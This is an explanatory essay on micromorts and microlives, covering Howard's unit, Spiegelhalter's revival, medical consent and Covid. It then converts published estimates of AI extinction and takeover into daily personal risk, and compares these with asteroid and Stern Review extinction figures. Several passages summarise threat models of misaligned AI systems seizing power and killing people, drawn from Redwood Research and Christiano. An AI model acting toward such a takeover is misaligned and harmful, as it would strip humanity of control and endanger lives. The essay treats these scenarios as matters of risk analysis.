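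The authors treat the last example as the classic mistake. A manager who tells a public meeting that his plant is safer than the drive there seems to be claiming that people ought to accept the smaller risk because they accept the larger, and that anyone who drives has given up the right to object. The authors reject both claims because driving is voluntary, familiar and partly under the driver's control, while the emissions are none of these. They think the peanut butter comparison is at least as bad. People don't regard peanut butter as dangerous, and parents who hear that it is riskier than the factory will probably feel patronised.

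The ranking came from the authors' experience, not experiments. Sandman later called some of the chapter's conclusions "seat-of-the-pants" and said research had not supported all of them, though he stood by the warning about the worst comparisons. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) tested the ranking on four groups of people in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* In their reply, *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990) said the main lesson was that communicators should try out their messages first.

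Comparing the probability of AI extinction with the risk of driving falls in the bottom rank. A top-ranked comparison would put several forecasters' estimates side by side, or one forecaster's estimates from different years. However, the chapter was written mainly for companies that wanted to reassure people, and much of the resentment it describes comes from the suspicion that a company is playing down a danger for profit. Someone who uses micromorts to warn people about AI may instead be suspected of exaggerating. The chapter also advises speakers who think a risk is large to choose comparisons that show it.

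### The revival in Britain

In their 2010 article for the online magazine *Plus*, Spiegelhalter and Pearson adopted Howard's micromort as a "friendly" unit for small lethal risks. They shared Howard's view that a probability is a judgement, but left out the price. Instead they offered a benchmark of one micromort a day from accidents and violence, which they describe as a "ration" of risk that people don't unduly worry about. This comes close to suggesting what level of risk is acceptable, a step that critics of the 1979 lists had objected to.

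Spiegelhalter also applied the unit to himself when a television producer wanted him to do something risky. He looked up the data on tandem skydives and estimated 7 micromorts for the jump, as he recounts in Understanding Uncertainty's *Living dangerously*. A man of his age had a yearly risk of about 7,000 micromorts from all causes. He equated the jump's risk with that of about an hour of ordinary life, but a thousandth of a year is nearly nine hours. The error makes little difference to whether he should have jumped, but it shows that even an expert can easily get such conversions wrong.

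The microlife followed in 2012. Spiegelhalter wanted people to have a common scale and to picture their habits as making them age faster or slower. When someone calls a thing risky, he wants to know "compared to what?", and he told Fischetti, in *How to Gain or Lose 30 Minutes of Life Every Day*, that "No one likes to get older faster." In his abstract, which Lumley (2012) quotes in full in *Slightly more dead*, Spiegelhalter wrote that the metaphor of ageing had already helped to persuade smokers to stop.

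Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, wrote that the health findings were already known and only their expression as lost life was new, but Cohen and Lee had expressed risks that way in 1979. Spiegelhalter's contribution was to state the loss as a daily rate. A 20-year-old smoker can easily ignore the loss of several years at the end of life, but five hours a day is harder to ignore. Several of Spiegelhalter's comparisons don't involve choosing a habit. Living in 2010 instead of 1910 was worth 15 microlives a day, and being a Swedish man instead of a Russian one was worth 21.

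Spiegelhalter then wrote *The Norm Chronicles* (2013) with the journalist Michael Blastland. The book follows three invented characters through the dangers of a lifetime: the anxious Prudence, the reckless Kelvin, and Norm, who is average in everything. It uses micromorts and microlives to describe these dangers, and it sets the statistics beside stories because people given the same figures can feel differently about a danger.

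### Medical consent

The public use of the micromort stays closest to Howard's in medicine, where a patient who agrees to an operation accepts a chance of death in return for a benefit. A doctor who says that an anaesthetic carries 10 micromorts can add that a marathon carries 7, a figure from Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk*. This gives the patient some idea of how small the risk is, but to decide whether to consent, they also need to know what would happen without the operation.

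A reader of the *Plus* article described the problem in a comment. Suppose a woman about to give birth has complications, and her doctor recommends a caesarean. The chart shows that a caesarean is more than twice as likely to kill the mother as a natural birth, so she might wonder whether to refuse. The reader suspected that women who refuse a recommended caesarean might face a very high risk, but the chart had no separate figure for them. The woman needs to compare having the operation with refusing it, given her complications. In the 1988 ranking, that sort of comparison is second from the top, far above one between an anaesthetic and a marathon.

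Microlives suit medical radiation because any cancer it caused would appear years later. Understanding Uncertainty, Spiegelhalter's website, puts a chest X-ray at about 2 microlives for a middle-aged person and a whole-body CT scan at about 180, or nearly four days. King's College London's *Concepts of Risk* also compares medical exposures with other dangers in days of lost life. Six of its figures are identical to Cohen and Lee's, including 2,250 days for male smokers and 2 days for diet drinks.

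Converting the danger of surgery into lost life expectancy can hide the immediate chance of death, which patients care about. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1978 study in which people facing an operation for lung cancer were as concerned about dying during the operation as about its effect on their life expectancy. A surgeon would serve these patients better by stating the immediate chance of death separately.

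### Covid-19

The risk from Covid-19 was hard to describe with a single number of micromorts because it depended so heavily on age. Between 7 March and 26 June 2020, death certificates in England and Wales mentioned the virus for one in 2.4 million children aged 5 to 14 (0.4 micromorts) and one in 49 people aged 90 or over (about 20,000 micromorts).

In *Use of "normal" risk to improve understanding of dangers of covid-19*, Spiegelhalter (2020) therefore compared the risk of dying from Covid with each age group's normal risk of dying from any cause. Among people aged 65 to 74, Covid deaths over those 112 days equalled 28 per cent of the usual number of deaths, as if each person had faced 31 extra days of normal risk. For the schoolchildren, it was two extra days.

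Those figures combine the chance of catching the virus with the chance of dying from it. His better-known comparison was about people who had already caught it. In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that the virus would kill 0.9 per cent of those infected, with separate rates for each age group. Spiegelhalter compared these rates with the official life tables and found that they roughly matched the chance of dying in a normal year, at least for adults over 20. He said in the Science Media Centre's *expert comment on individual and population risk of COVID-19* that an infected person would face a year's worth of risk in a few weeks.

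He checked this against the totals. The Imperial team expected about 510,000 deaths if the virus spread unopposed and infected 80 per cent of the population. If it infected everyone, there would be 637,500 deaths, compared with about 616,000 deaths in the UK in a normal year.

Some people took him to mean that the virus added nothing to their risk, since they would have faced a year's risk anyway. He had to explain that the second risk comes on top of the first. If the chance of dying from Covid is p and the chance of dying from something else is also p, and the two are independent, then

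chance of dying this year = 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

For someone with a normal risk of 1 per cent, infection almost doubles the total, to 1.99 per cent. For a frail person with a normal risk of 60 per cent, the total rises to 84 per cent, not 120. The misreading is easy to make, and a sentence such as "the risk from AI equals your risk from driving" could lead to it too. The AI risk would be added to the risk from driving.

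By July, newer estimates put the death rate among infected people at 1.3 per cent. The risk rose more steeply with age than normal mortality, by 12.8 per cent for each extra year compared with about 10 per cent. Infection therefore added more than a year's normal risk for people over 55 and less for younger people. Spiegelhalter warned that these were averages. People who were already ill carried much of the risk, so most healthy people's risk was far below the figure for their age. The comparison also omitted long illness and the danger of infecting others.

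The comparison worked because the risk of dying from Covid and the normal risk of dying both rise with age. A risk that is the same for everyone doesn't follow that pattern. On the mortality figures given earlier, an extra 1,000 micromorts is about a year's normal risk for a man of 35, but only about a week's for a man of 80.

### How popular accounts describe the micromort

By this time, most explanations of the micromort left out the price. Gizmodo describes the unit as a failed attempt to find a term for small risks that wouldn't frighten people. One of Gizmodo's examples, Miami's drinking water, is also on Wilson's list.

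A Scientific American article explains that calculating micromorts requires detailed statistics on how many people do something and how many of them die. By that definition, nobody could give a figure for AI extinction, because it has never happened. Howard's definition allows one because it also covers degrees of belief. The article also leaves out his next step, working out how much money to pay to avoid a risk or accept for taking it. Its author, a nervous flyer, plans to remember how few micromorts a flight carries and hopes this will help.

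## What daily personal risk do published AI extinction estimates imply?

AI extinction estimates that state a time span imply a risk of about 0.13 to about 29 micromorts per person per day. The low figure comes from the median answer of a group of skilled forecasters in 2022. The high figure comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

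The arithmetic for converting an extinction estimate to a daily risk is the same as for any other chance of death, but most published estimates either aren't about death or have no time frame.

### The conversion

Turning an estimate into micromorts per day takes five steps.

1. Fix the event, which must be one that kills people.
2. Fix the time span, in days. Call it T.
3. Remove any condition. If the estimate is "20 per cent if superintelligence is built", multiply it by the chance that someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) early enough for the event to fall within the time span.
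4. Multiply by the chance that a given person dies if the event happens. For extinction this is 1. The result is p, the person's chance of dying from AI during the period.
5. Spread p over the days. The daily hazard rate is −ln(1 − p)/T, and multiplying it by a million gives micromorts per day.

The formula in the last step assumes that the hazard rate, h, is the same every day. The chance of surviving T days is then e^(−hT). Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for h gives h = −ln(1 − p)/T.

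For small probabilities, dividing p by T gives nearly the same answer. A 10 per cent risk over ten years comes to 28.8 micromorts a day by the formula and 27.4 by division. At 50 per cent the two answers are 190 and 137, because fewer people survive to face the risk on later days. When p is close to 1, a small change in p makes a large difference to the formula's result. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.9 per cent, while Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gives 99.99. Over a hundred years, those two figures would come to 189 and 252 micromorts a day.

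Skipping the middle steps can change the result greatly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of superintelligence within 20 years, a 20 per cent chance that it then takes over in that time, and a 50 per cent chance that a given person dies as a result. The product is 6 per cent, or 8.5 micromorts a day. A newspaper that reported only the 20 per cent and treated it as the chance of death would get 31 micromorts a day.

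Many figures cannot be converted into micromorts because they cover harms that need not kill everyone. Scribner charts a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030. They gave 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8 per cent for false information. Treating the 12.8 per cent as everyone's chance of death over five years would give 75 micromorts a day from misinformation, the same as the minimum daily risk from safety lapses in an English hospital.

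Readers can easily overlook the conditions attached to extinction estimates because headlines drop them. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that their answers assume someone develops AI that can outperform humans at every task. The survey's overall forecast was a 50 per cent chance of such AI by 2047. For someone who accepts that forecast, a 10 per cent conditional chance of an extremely bad outcome means at most a 5 per cent chance of one by 2047.

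The condition that human-level AI is built matters less to people who are nearly sure it will be. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that three-quarters of one group of forecasters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Half of the group expected such AI by 2030, and 90 per cent expected it by 2040. But even a forecaster who is certain of human-level AI by 2040 hasn't said how long afterwards the bad outcome would come, so the time span needed to calculate a daily risk is still missing.

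The chance that a given person dies matters most for estimates of an AI takeover. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that if misaligned AI systems seize power, about 50 per cent of the people alive will die, on average, with about a 25 per cent chance of extinction.

Redwood Research considers three ways in which people might die. AI systems might kill them to win or keep power. They might expand industry until humans could no longer live on Earth, which accounts for most of the extinction risk. A few might want people dead for its own sake. But keeping humans alive would take a tiny share of such systems' resources, so even slight concern for people might save them. Redwood Research thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that the AI systems would care enough to prevent mass deaths from industrial expansion. In the 75 per cent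 of cases without extinction, it expects about 35 per cent of people to die from all causes combined. The expected share of people killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

Even this figure needs adjusting before it is converted to micromorts, because it includes some fates other than death, such as AI systems altering someone's mind without consent until they become a very different person. It also counts as extinction anything that kills everyone within 300 years of the takeover, whereas an estimate for the next ten years should include only deaths in that period. Others expect far more deaths, and one calculation gives 89 per cent.

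### Hubinger's 10 per cent

Hubinger's estimate is unusually easy to convert. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic to warn the public. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

The event is the death of everyone, so the chance that a given person dies if it happens is 1. The time span is ten years, or about 3,652 days, and he states no condition. So

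−ln(1 − 0.10) / 3,652 = 0.1054 / 3,652 = 0.0000288,

which is about 29 micromorts a day. Since he wrote "more than" 10 per cent, this is a minimum.

A small change in wording would greatly change the daily risk figure. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036, but Coxon had written that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and Axios introduced all the warnings as about "this decade". Anyone who took Hubinger's 10 per cent to mean by the end of 2030 would get 67 micromorts a day, more than twice the figure for the full ten years.

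At the 2025 death rates, a daily risk of 29 micromorts equals the risk of driving about 2,600 miles in the United States or 6,400 miles in Great Britain. An American who drives 10,000 miles a year would face as much risk from AI in four days as from driving in a year. The daily risk is also nearly that of having three general anaesthetics. Over a year, the total is slightly more than the risk of one operation that kills 1 per cent of patients.

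How much 29 micromorts a day would add to a person's risk of dying depends on their age. For a man of 35, it is about 11 times his normal daily risk from all causes. It would double the risk for a man of about 62 and raise it by about a fifth for a man of 80.

For a young adult with about 57 years left, one micromort shortens life expectancy by one microlife, so 29 micromorts a day equal 29 microlives, or more than 14 hours of life expectancy lost each day. This is nearly three times the ten microlives a man loses each day by smoking 20 cigarettes. A man of 35 would lose 23 microlives a day to AI, and a man of 80 would lose fewer than five.

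But smoking shortens life expectancy more in total, because the smoker loses ten microlives a day until he dies, while Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years. For a man of 35 with 45 years left, a 10 per cent chance of dying, on average about five years from now, shortens life expectancy by a tenth of 40 years, or four years. Smoking shortens it by 7.7 years. "Nearly three times as bad as smoking" is therefore accurate for a young adult's daily loss but not for the total.

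Comparisons with a single event can also obscure the time span. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would probably hear this as the risk of their own flight, or 100,000 micromorts in a few hours. Hubinger's estimate spreads the same risk over ten years.

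### Other estimates

The lowest figures come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, exchanged arguments about threats to humanity with specialists in those threats. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, or 0.13 micromorts a day, and the specialists' was 3 per cent, or about 1.1 a day.

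The survey of AI researchers mentioned above followed a year later, with 2,778 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four slightly different ways. The median answer was 5 per cent for three of the questions and 10 per cent for the other. Only one question set a limit of a hundred years, and its median of 5 per cent comes to 1.4 micromorts a day. The mean for the same period, 14.4 per cent according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, comes to 4.3. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean far above the median, so using the mean instead triples the daily risk.

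Newer surveys tend to give higher estimates, but they questioned different people. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a meeting of leaders in existential-risk work estimated the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25 per cent, which is about 11 micromorts a day if everyone dies in either outcome. Some respondents clearly didn't expect everyone to die. One put extinction itself below 10 per cent and saw most of the danger in disempowerment. If half of all people die in these outcomes, the risk falls to about 5 micromorts a day.

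*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports even higher estimates from the audience at a Harvard University debate. Before the event, their median answer for extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40 and 60 per cent, but the question set no time limit and asked about AI that advances "unimpeded". The audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject, so their answers are a poor guide to what other people think.

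The table sets "the chance that a given person dies" to 1 throughout. The results for events that include disempowerment are therefore upper limits.

| Who and when | Event and time span | Probability | Micromorts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.13 |
| Specialists, 2022 (median) | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1.1 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 1.4 |
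| AI researchers, 2023 (mean) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years | 14.4% | 4.3 |
| People in existential-risk work, 2026 (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 11 |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | more than 10% | more than 29 |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% | no time span, event unclear |
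| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | no time span, event unclear |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2026 | p(doom) | 10–20% | no time span |
| Neel Nanda, 2026 | AI leads to extinction | at least 10% | no time span |
| Harvard audience, published 2026 (median) | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% | no time span |

Bengio and Hinton are pioneers of modern AI, Amodei runs Anthropic, and Nanda is a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His 10 per cent would be 29 micromorts a day over ten years, about 4 if it runs to 2100, and 2.9 over a century. The tenfold difference depends on the time period, which the published figure doesn't specify. For this reason, Simon Fraser University's *Published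 p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart accompanying a book on AI and extinction, warns readers to compare such numbers carefully.

People who think the danger is negligible are also harder to put in a table, because they often give no number. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), a mathematician argues that current AI comes nowhere near the runaway self-improvement that extinction scenarios need, and calls predictions of imminent extinction irresponsible, but gives no probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate as less than 0.01 per cent, while Scribner quotes him as saying that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. If the 0.01 per cent covers the period up to 2100, it comes to less than 0.004 micromorts a day.

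Published estimates vary so widely that almost any comparison with driving can be supported by one of them. AE Studio's *AGI Is Probably What Will Kill You*, an essay from a software company, says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, is 10, 100 or 1,000 times as likely to kill its readers as an erratic driver, depending on whose estimate they believe. An American who drives 10,000 miles a year takes on about 0.3 micromorts a day. Hubinger's minimum is nearly 100 times that, the researchers' median is about five times, and the superforecasters' median is less than half. A thousand times the risk of driving would be 300 micromorts a day, or a 67 per cent chance of death in ten years. The essay also counts loss of autonomy along with death, so part of its comparison isn't about dying.

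### Where the 200-fold spread comes from

Hubinger's daily figure is about 215 times the superforecasters'. His higher probability accounts for a factor of about 28 after the logarithm, and his shorter period (ten years rather than 78) for a factor of 7.8.

The second factor may not reflect any disagreement. A superforecaster who gives 0.38 per cent by 2100 could believe that nearly all of the danger falls in one decade. If all of it did, the daily figure for that decade would be 1.0 micromorts, not 0.13. Likewise, if Hubinger thought there was no further risk after 2036, his 10 per cent would average about 4 a day up to 2100. The two sides would still differ by a factor of almost 30 because they disagree about the probability.

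Hubinger's daily figure is 27 times that of the tournament's specialists, mostly because his estimate covers a shorter time span. His higher probability accounts for only a factor of 3.5.

People at the 2026 meeting gave a daily figure about 80 times that of the superforecasters. Both groups were asked about the period up to 2100, so the time span can't explain the gap. Part of it arises because the 2026 question included disempowerment. If half of the people die in such outcomes, the ratio falls to about 37. The rest must come from who answered and when. The superforecasters answered before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the others answered more than three years later, after AI had advanced greatly. The people at the meeting also work on these dangers, often because they already thought them serious. Comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of new evidence from the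 effect of selection. That would require asking the superforecasters again.

Medians also hide most of the disagreement within a group. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, estimates from the tournament's superforecasters and specialists ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th. The low estimate implies a total risk from AI up to 2100 of about one micromort, the same as a single 91-mile drive in the United States, while the high estimate implies 16 micromorts every day. These risks differ by a factor of nearly 500,000, compared with 200 between the groups in the table.

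### Uneven risk

The figure of 29 micromorts a day is an average over ten years, not an estimate of the risk today. The formula assumes that every day is equally dangerous, which almost nobody who worries about AI extinction believes. Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", as Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports. He was worried about future systems that can improve themselves. Scribner notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report also found current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

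If the daily risk is below average early in the decade, it must be above average later. If the whole 10 per cent falls within two of the ten years, perhaps just after a company builds the first superintelligence, the risk is about 144 micromorts a day in those two years and zero in the other eight. A less extreme version puts 1 per cent in the first five years and the other 9 in the last five, which gives 5.5 micromorts a day at first and 52 later. In both cases the chance of surviving the decade is 90 per cent.

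The average therefore works for comparing a decade of AI risk with a decade of driving, but not for comparing today's AI risk with today's drive, as readers may do when given a daily figure. A driver who covers the same distance each day faces a fairly steady risk, so an average from last year's deaths is a reasonable guide to today's risk. But forecasters disagree about when the danger from AI would come, and this is one of their main disagreements.

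The rate also doesn't describe the risk in later years. If 29 micromorts a day continued until 2100, the chance of extinction by then would be 54 per cent, a claim Hubinger hasn't made. A forecaster can avoid these problems by giving a separate probability for each year. Applying the formula to each year then produces a daily figure that rises and falls with the forecast.

### A warning that can't be converted

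In November 2026, two months after Hubinger's post, Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano formerly led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of its foundation. Many people would consider his warning more alarming than Hubinger's, but nobody can convert it into micromorts. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his explanation that in a takeover, AI systems with goals of their own would decide what happens on Earth, and even a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

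The statement has a time span, but "high" isn't a number, and the event is a takeover, which some or all people might survive. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if humans couldn't keep the environment habitable. Calculating a chance of death would require numbers for both "reasonably likely" and "many".

His earlier statements have similar gaps. In September he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Converting this to a daily risk would require the probability that somebody builds it that way, a date, and a number for "could". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, also quotes him that month on a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in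 the very near term", which gives neither a probability nor a date.

Constantin (2026) later reported a number in the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Combining that probability with Redwood Research's estimate that half of all people would die gives a 5 per cent chance of death in a year, or 140 micromorts a day. With the 89 per cent estimate, the result is 255. Both calculations assume that the deaths would follow within the same year. Neither result is Christiano's own estimate, because both combine one person's probability of takeover with someone else's guess about how many people would die.

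Some reports of the lectures hint at the size of the risk. According to Wells's subheading, Christiano said that AI will probably kill most of us. If "probably" and "most" each mean more than half, a given person's chance of being killed is above 25 per cent, though the subheading doesn't say when. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) links to another Newsweek story, which says he warned that an AI accident is the most likely reason "you" will die.

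The strength of the claim that AI is a person's most likely cause of death depends on the period it covers. No single ordinary cause accounts for more than about a quarter of deaths in Britain, so over a whole lifetime AI would need at least a 20 per cent probability of killing a person to be sure of ranking first. For a 25-year-old over the next three years, all other causes together come to only about 1,100 micromorts, so a probability of little more than 0.1 per cent would be enough.

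### AI against every other cause of death

In 2022 a 23-year-old man in Britain, writing under a pseudonym, worked out whether AI was his most likely reason to die young, meaning within the next 30 years. He combined an AI forecast with a life table, and didn't use micromorts or assume the risk was spread evenly.

1. He took the probability that AGI arrives in each future year from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.
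2. He multiplied each year's probability by 7.9 per cent. This was the chance, according to a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, that AGI leads to an existential catastrophe.
3. He took his chance of dying from anything else in each year from British life tables.
4. He added up both sets of probabilities as far as 2052.

The 30-year totals were 3.7 per cent for AI and 5.3 per cent for natural causes, which he took to include everything in the life table, even accidents. If he died within that period, the chance that AI would be the cause was therefore 3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3), or 41 per cent. No ordinary cause accounts for more than about a quarter of deaths, so none would exceed roughly 1.3 per cent, which made AI the most likely single cause by a wide margin. Spread evenly over the 30 years, the two totals are 3.4 and 5.0 micromorts a day.

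The year-by-year method handles uneven timing much better than a single average, but it still simplifies. Multiplying the two forecasts assumes that the catastrophe happens in the year AGI arrives, though it might come later. The 7.9 per cent also stays the same whether AGI arrives in 2025 or 2050, although the writer thought the danger would be greater if it came early, because researchers would have had less time to make it safe.

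The result also depends heavily on his age and the 30-year limit. Over a long enough period, his chance of dying from natural causes approaches 100 per cent, while the AI figure cannot exceed 7.9 per cent. Even over 30 years, a man of 60 has roughly a 75 per cent chance of dying from ordinary causes by Gompertz's law, far more than the 3.7 per cent from AI.

A larger problem is that 7.9 per cent isn't a probability of death. Carlsmith was mainly concerned with humanity losing power to AI, which people could survive. By counting every existential catastrophe as his own death, the writer in effect set the fourth step of the conversion to 1.

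If we put that step back and assume that half of all people die in such a catastrophe, the AI figure drops from 3.7 to 1.85 per cent, and AI's share of his chance of dying young drops from 41 to 26 per cent. The AI figure is still higher than the 1.3 per cent for the largest ordinary cause, and would fall below it only if a catastrophe killed fewer than about 36 per cent of people.

He also thought the published inputs were too low. His own guess was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2040 and a 25 per cent chance of existential catastrophe given AGI. That implies at least a 12.5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2052, more than twice his risk of dying from natural causes. Even if the catastrophe killed only half of all people, AI would be more likely to kill him in the 30 years to 2052 than everything else combined.

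## What happened when other catastrophes were stated as personal risk?

Before anyone converted AI forecasts into micromorts, people had stated the dangers of asteroids, nuclear war and human extinction in general as personal risks. The estimated asteroid risk fell by more than 90% as astronomers surveyed the sky. The extinction figure was an assumption taken from an economic model. The nuclear estimate helped people decide whether to leave London in March 2022, although a nuclear expert put the risk about fifteen times higher.

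### Asteroids and plane crashes

In 1994 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison wrote in *Nature* that a person is about as likely to die in an asteroid or comet impact as in a plane crash, and more likely to die that way than from fireworks accidents, terrorist bombs or grizzly bears. Ball reported the claim for The Independent in *Beware bolts from the blue*, and had to explain how the risk could be so high when there was no authenticated case of a meteorite killing anyone.

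The explanation is that nearly all the risk comes from very rare, very large impacts. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, set out the arithmetic. They assume that an object a little under two kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years. Its dust would cool the climate and ruin harvests everywhere, and about 1.5 billion people, roughly a quarter of humanity at the time, would die. So

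yearly risk per person ≈ 1/500,000 × 1/4 = 1/2,000,000,

or half a micromort. After adding the tsunamis that impacts in the ocean would cause, they arrive at a lifetime risk of about 1 in 20,000, which is 50 micromorts. They didn't know how large an impact had to be to ruin harvests worldwide, so they gave a range from 10 to 200.

Very little of the risk from impacts is a risk of extinction. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs might kill almost everyone, but happens only about once in 100 million years. With five billion people on Earth, that averages 50 deaths a year, compared with 3,000 from smaller, more common impacts. Morrison and colleagues put the yearly chance that a large comet causes human extinction below one in 100 million, or 0.01 micromorts, and Hubinger's estimate for AI is about a million times that figure.

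The average of 1,000 deaths a year also comes from a rare impact that would kill a billion people at once, although it may sound like a steady toll. The chance of a globally catastrophic impact during a 70-year life is about 1 in 7,000, whereas planes crash every year. *The Danger from Asteroid Impact*, published by the asteroid survey ATLAS, calls the comparison with plane crashes misleading for this reason. The average is still correct for someone who only wants to know their own chance of dying, but it would be a poor guide for an insurer. In *Harris on Terrorism and Asteroid Risks*, the astronomer Alan Harris says he would charge about the same premium for death by asteroid as for death by terrorism, but points out that an asteroid would kill him along with his customers, so he would never have to pay out.

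The asteroid figure soon began to fall. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years, a search called the Spaceguard Survey. *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman, 2004) describes the survey's effect on the expected number of deaths.

- The original estimate was about 3,000 deaths a year worldwide.
- By 2004 it was about 1,000. Astronomers now thought that there were fewer large asteroids, and that an impact had to be bigger to cause a global disaster.
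- Chapman expected about 155 once the survey was complete. Astronomers had already found 55 per cent of the large asteroids, and none of those would hit the Earth in the next century.

Among six billion people, 155 deaths a year gives each person a risk of less than two micromorts over a 70-year life. Harris's estimates of lifetime risk also fell, first from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 100,000 because searches had ruled out about half the danger. Discover's *Death by meteorite* reports his later figure of 1 in 700,000, or 1.4 micromorts. By then the order of the 1994 list had changed too. Slate's *I recently wrote about the odds of getting hit by a meteorite* (2008) told readers they were more likely to die in a fireworks accident than in an impact.

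The 1993 estimate of 50 micromorts was based on what astronomers knew at the time. The asteroids' courses stayed the same, but most of the estimated risk disappeared once astronomers had tracked the large ones and found that none was heading for the Earth. Better evidence could lower or raise an AI estimate just as much, but there is no catalogue of dangerous AI systems to work through.

For *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), Nugent, Andersen and colleagues simulated the orbits of five million asteroids over 150 years, and three hit the Earth. Scaled to the estimated 22,800 real asteroids larger than 140 metres, that gives about one impact every 11,000 years, or a 1 in 155 chance during a 71-year life. The same study puts the lifetime chance of being hit by lightning at 1 in 11,000, according to Science News Explores' *Analyze This*. The asteroid impact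 is more likely, but it can happen anywhere on Earth, while the lightning has to hit one particular person. Nugent and colleagues note this difference and show the chance of dying separately, because an asteroid that falls in the ocean may kill nobody.

The probability of human extinction is also each person's probability of dying in it, because extinction kills everyone. If some people would survive an AI takeover, its probability is easy to confuse with an individual's risk of dying in it, which is lower on average. Comparing a p(doom) that includes such takeovers with an individual's risk from lightning would make this mistake.

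### Extinction and car crashes

Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* that if the chance of extinction was 0.1 per cent a year, extinction was more than five times likelier than a car crash to kill a typical person.

A risk of 0.1 per cent a year is 1,000 micromorts a year, or 2.7 a day, and comes to 9.5 per cent over a century (1 − 0.999^100). In the United States, about one person in 9,395 died in a car crash each year, which is 106 micromorts, and one in 120 over a lifetime. By these figures the first risk is at least nine times the risk of dying in a car crash, so "more than five times" was cautious. A ratio of about five would follow from a lifetime crash risk just under 2 per cent, and *The end is nigh!*, a BioEdge news item on the report, puts that risk "below 2%".

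The weak point was the 0.1 per cent figure, which came from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. Economists who compare costs today with benefits in a hundred years have to decide how much weight to give people who aren't born yet. The review gave them slightly less weight because it assumed a 0.1 per cent chance each year that humanity would die out. It did not present that number as a finding about how likely extinction was.

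Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, traces how a 2016 report by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues used the number. The report's main text said that the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Sandman considers this wording technically accurate but misleading, although Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledged elsewhere that nobody can estimate the risk robustly. A full-page pull-quote then repeated the sentence and called the Stern Review's assumption an estimate, introducing the car-crash comparison with the words "If this estimate is correct".

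On 29 April 2016, The Atlantic published Robinson Meyer's article "Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely", with the comparison in the subtitle. A blog copy, *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016), preserves the original opening, which calls the comparison a "startling statistic" about the average American and omits the "if". Another copy, *the most important report ever human* (2016), includes Meyer's statement that the Stern Review had "estimated" the risk.

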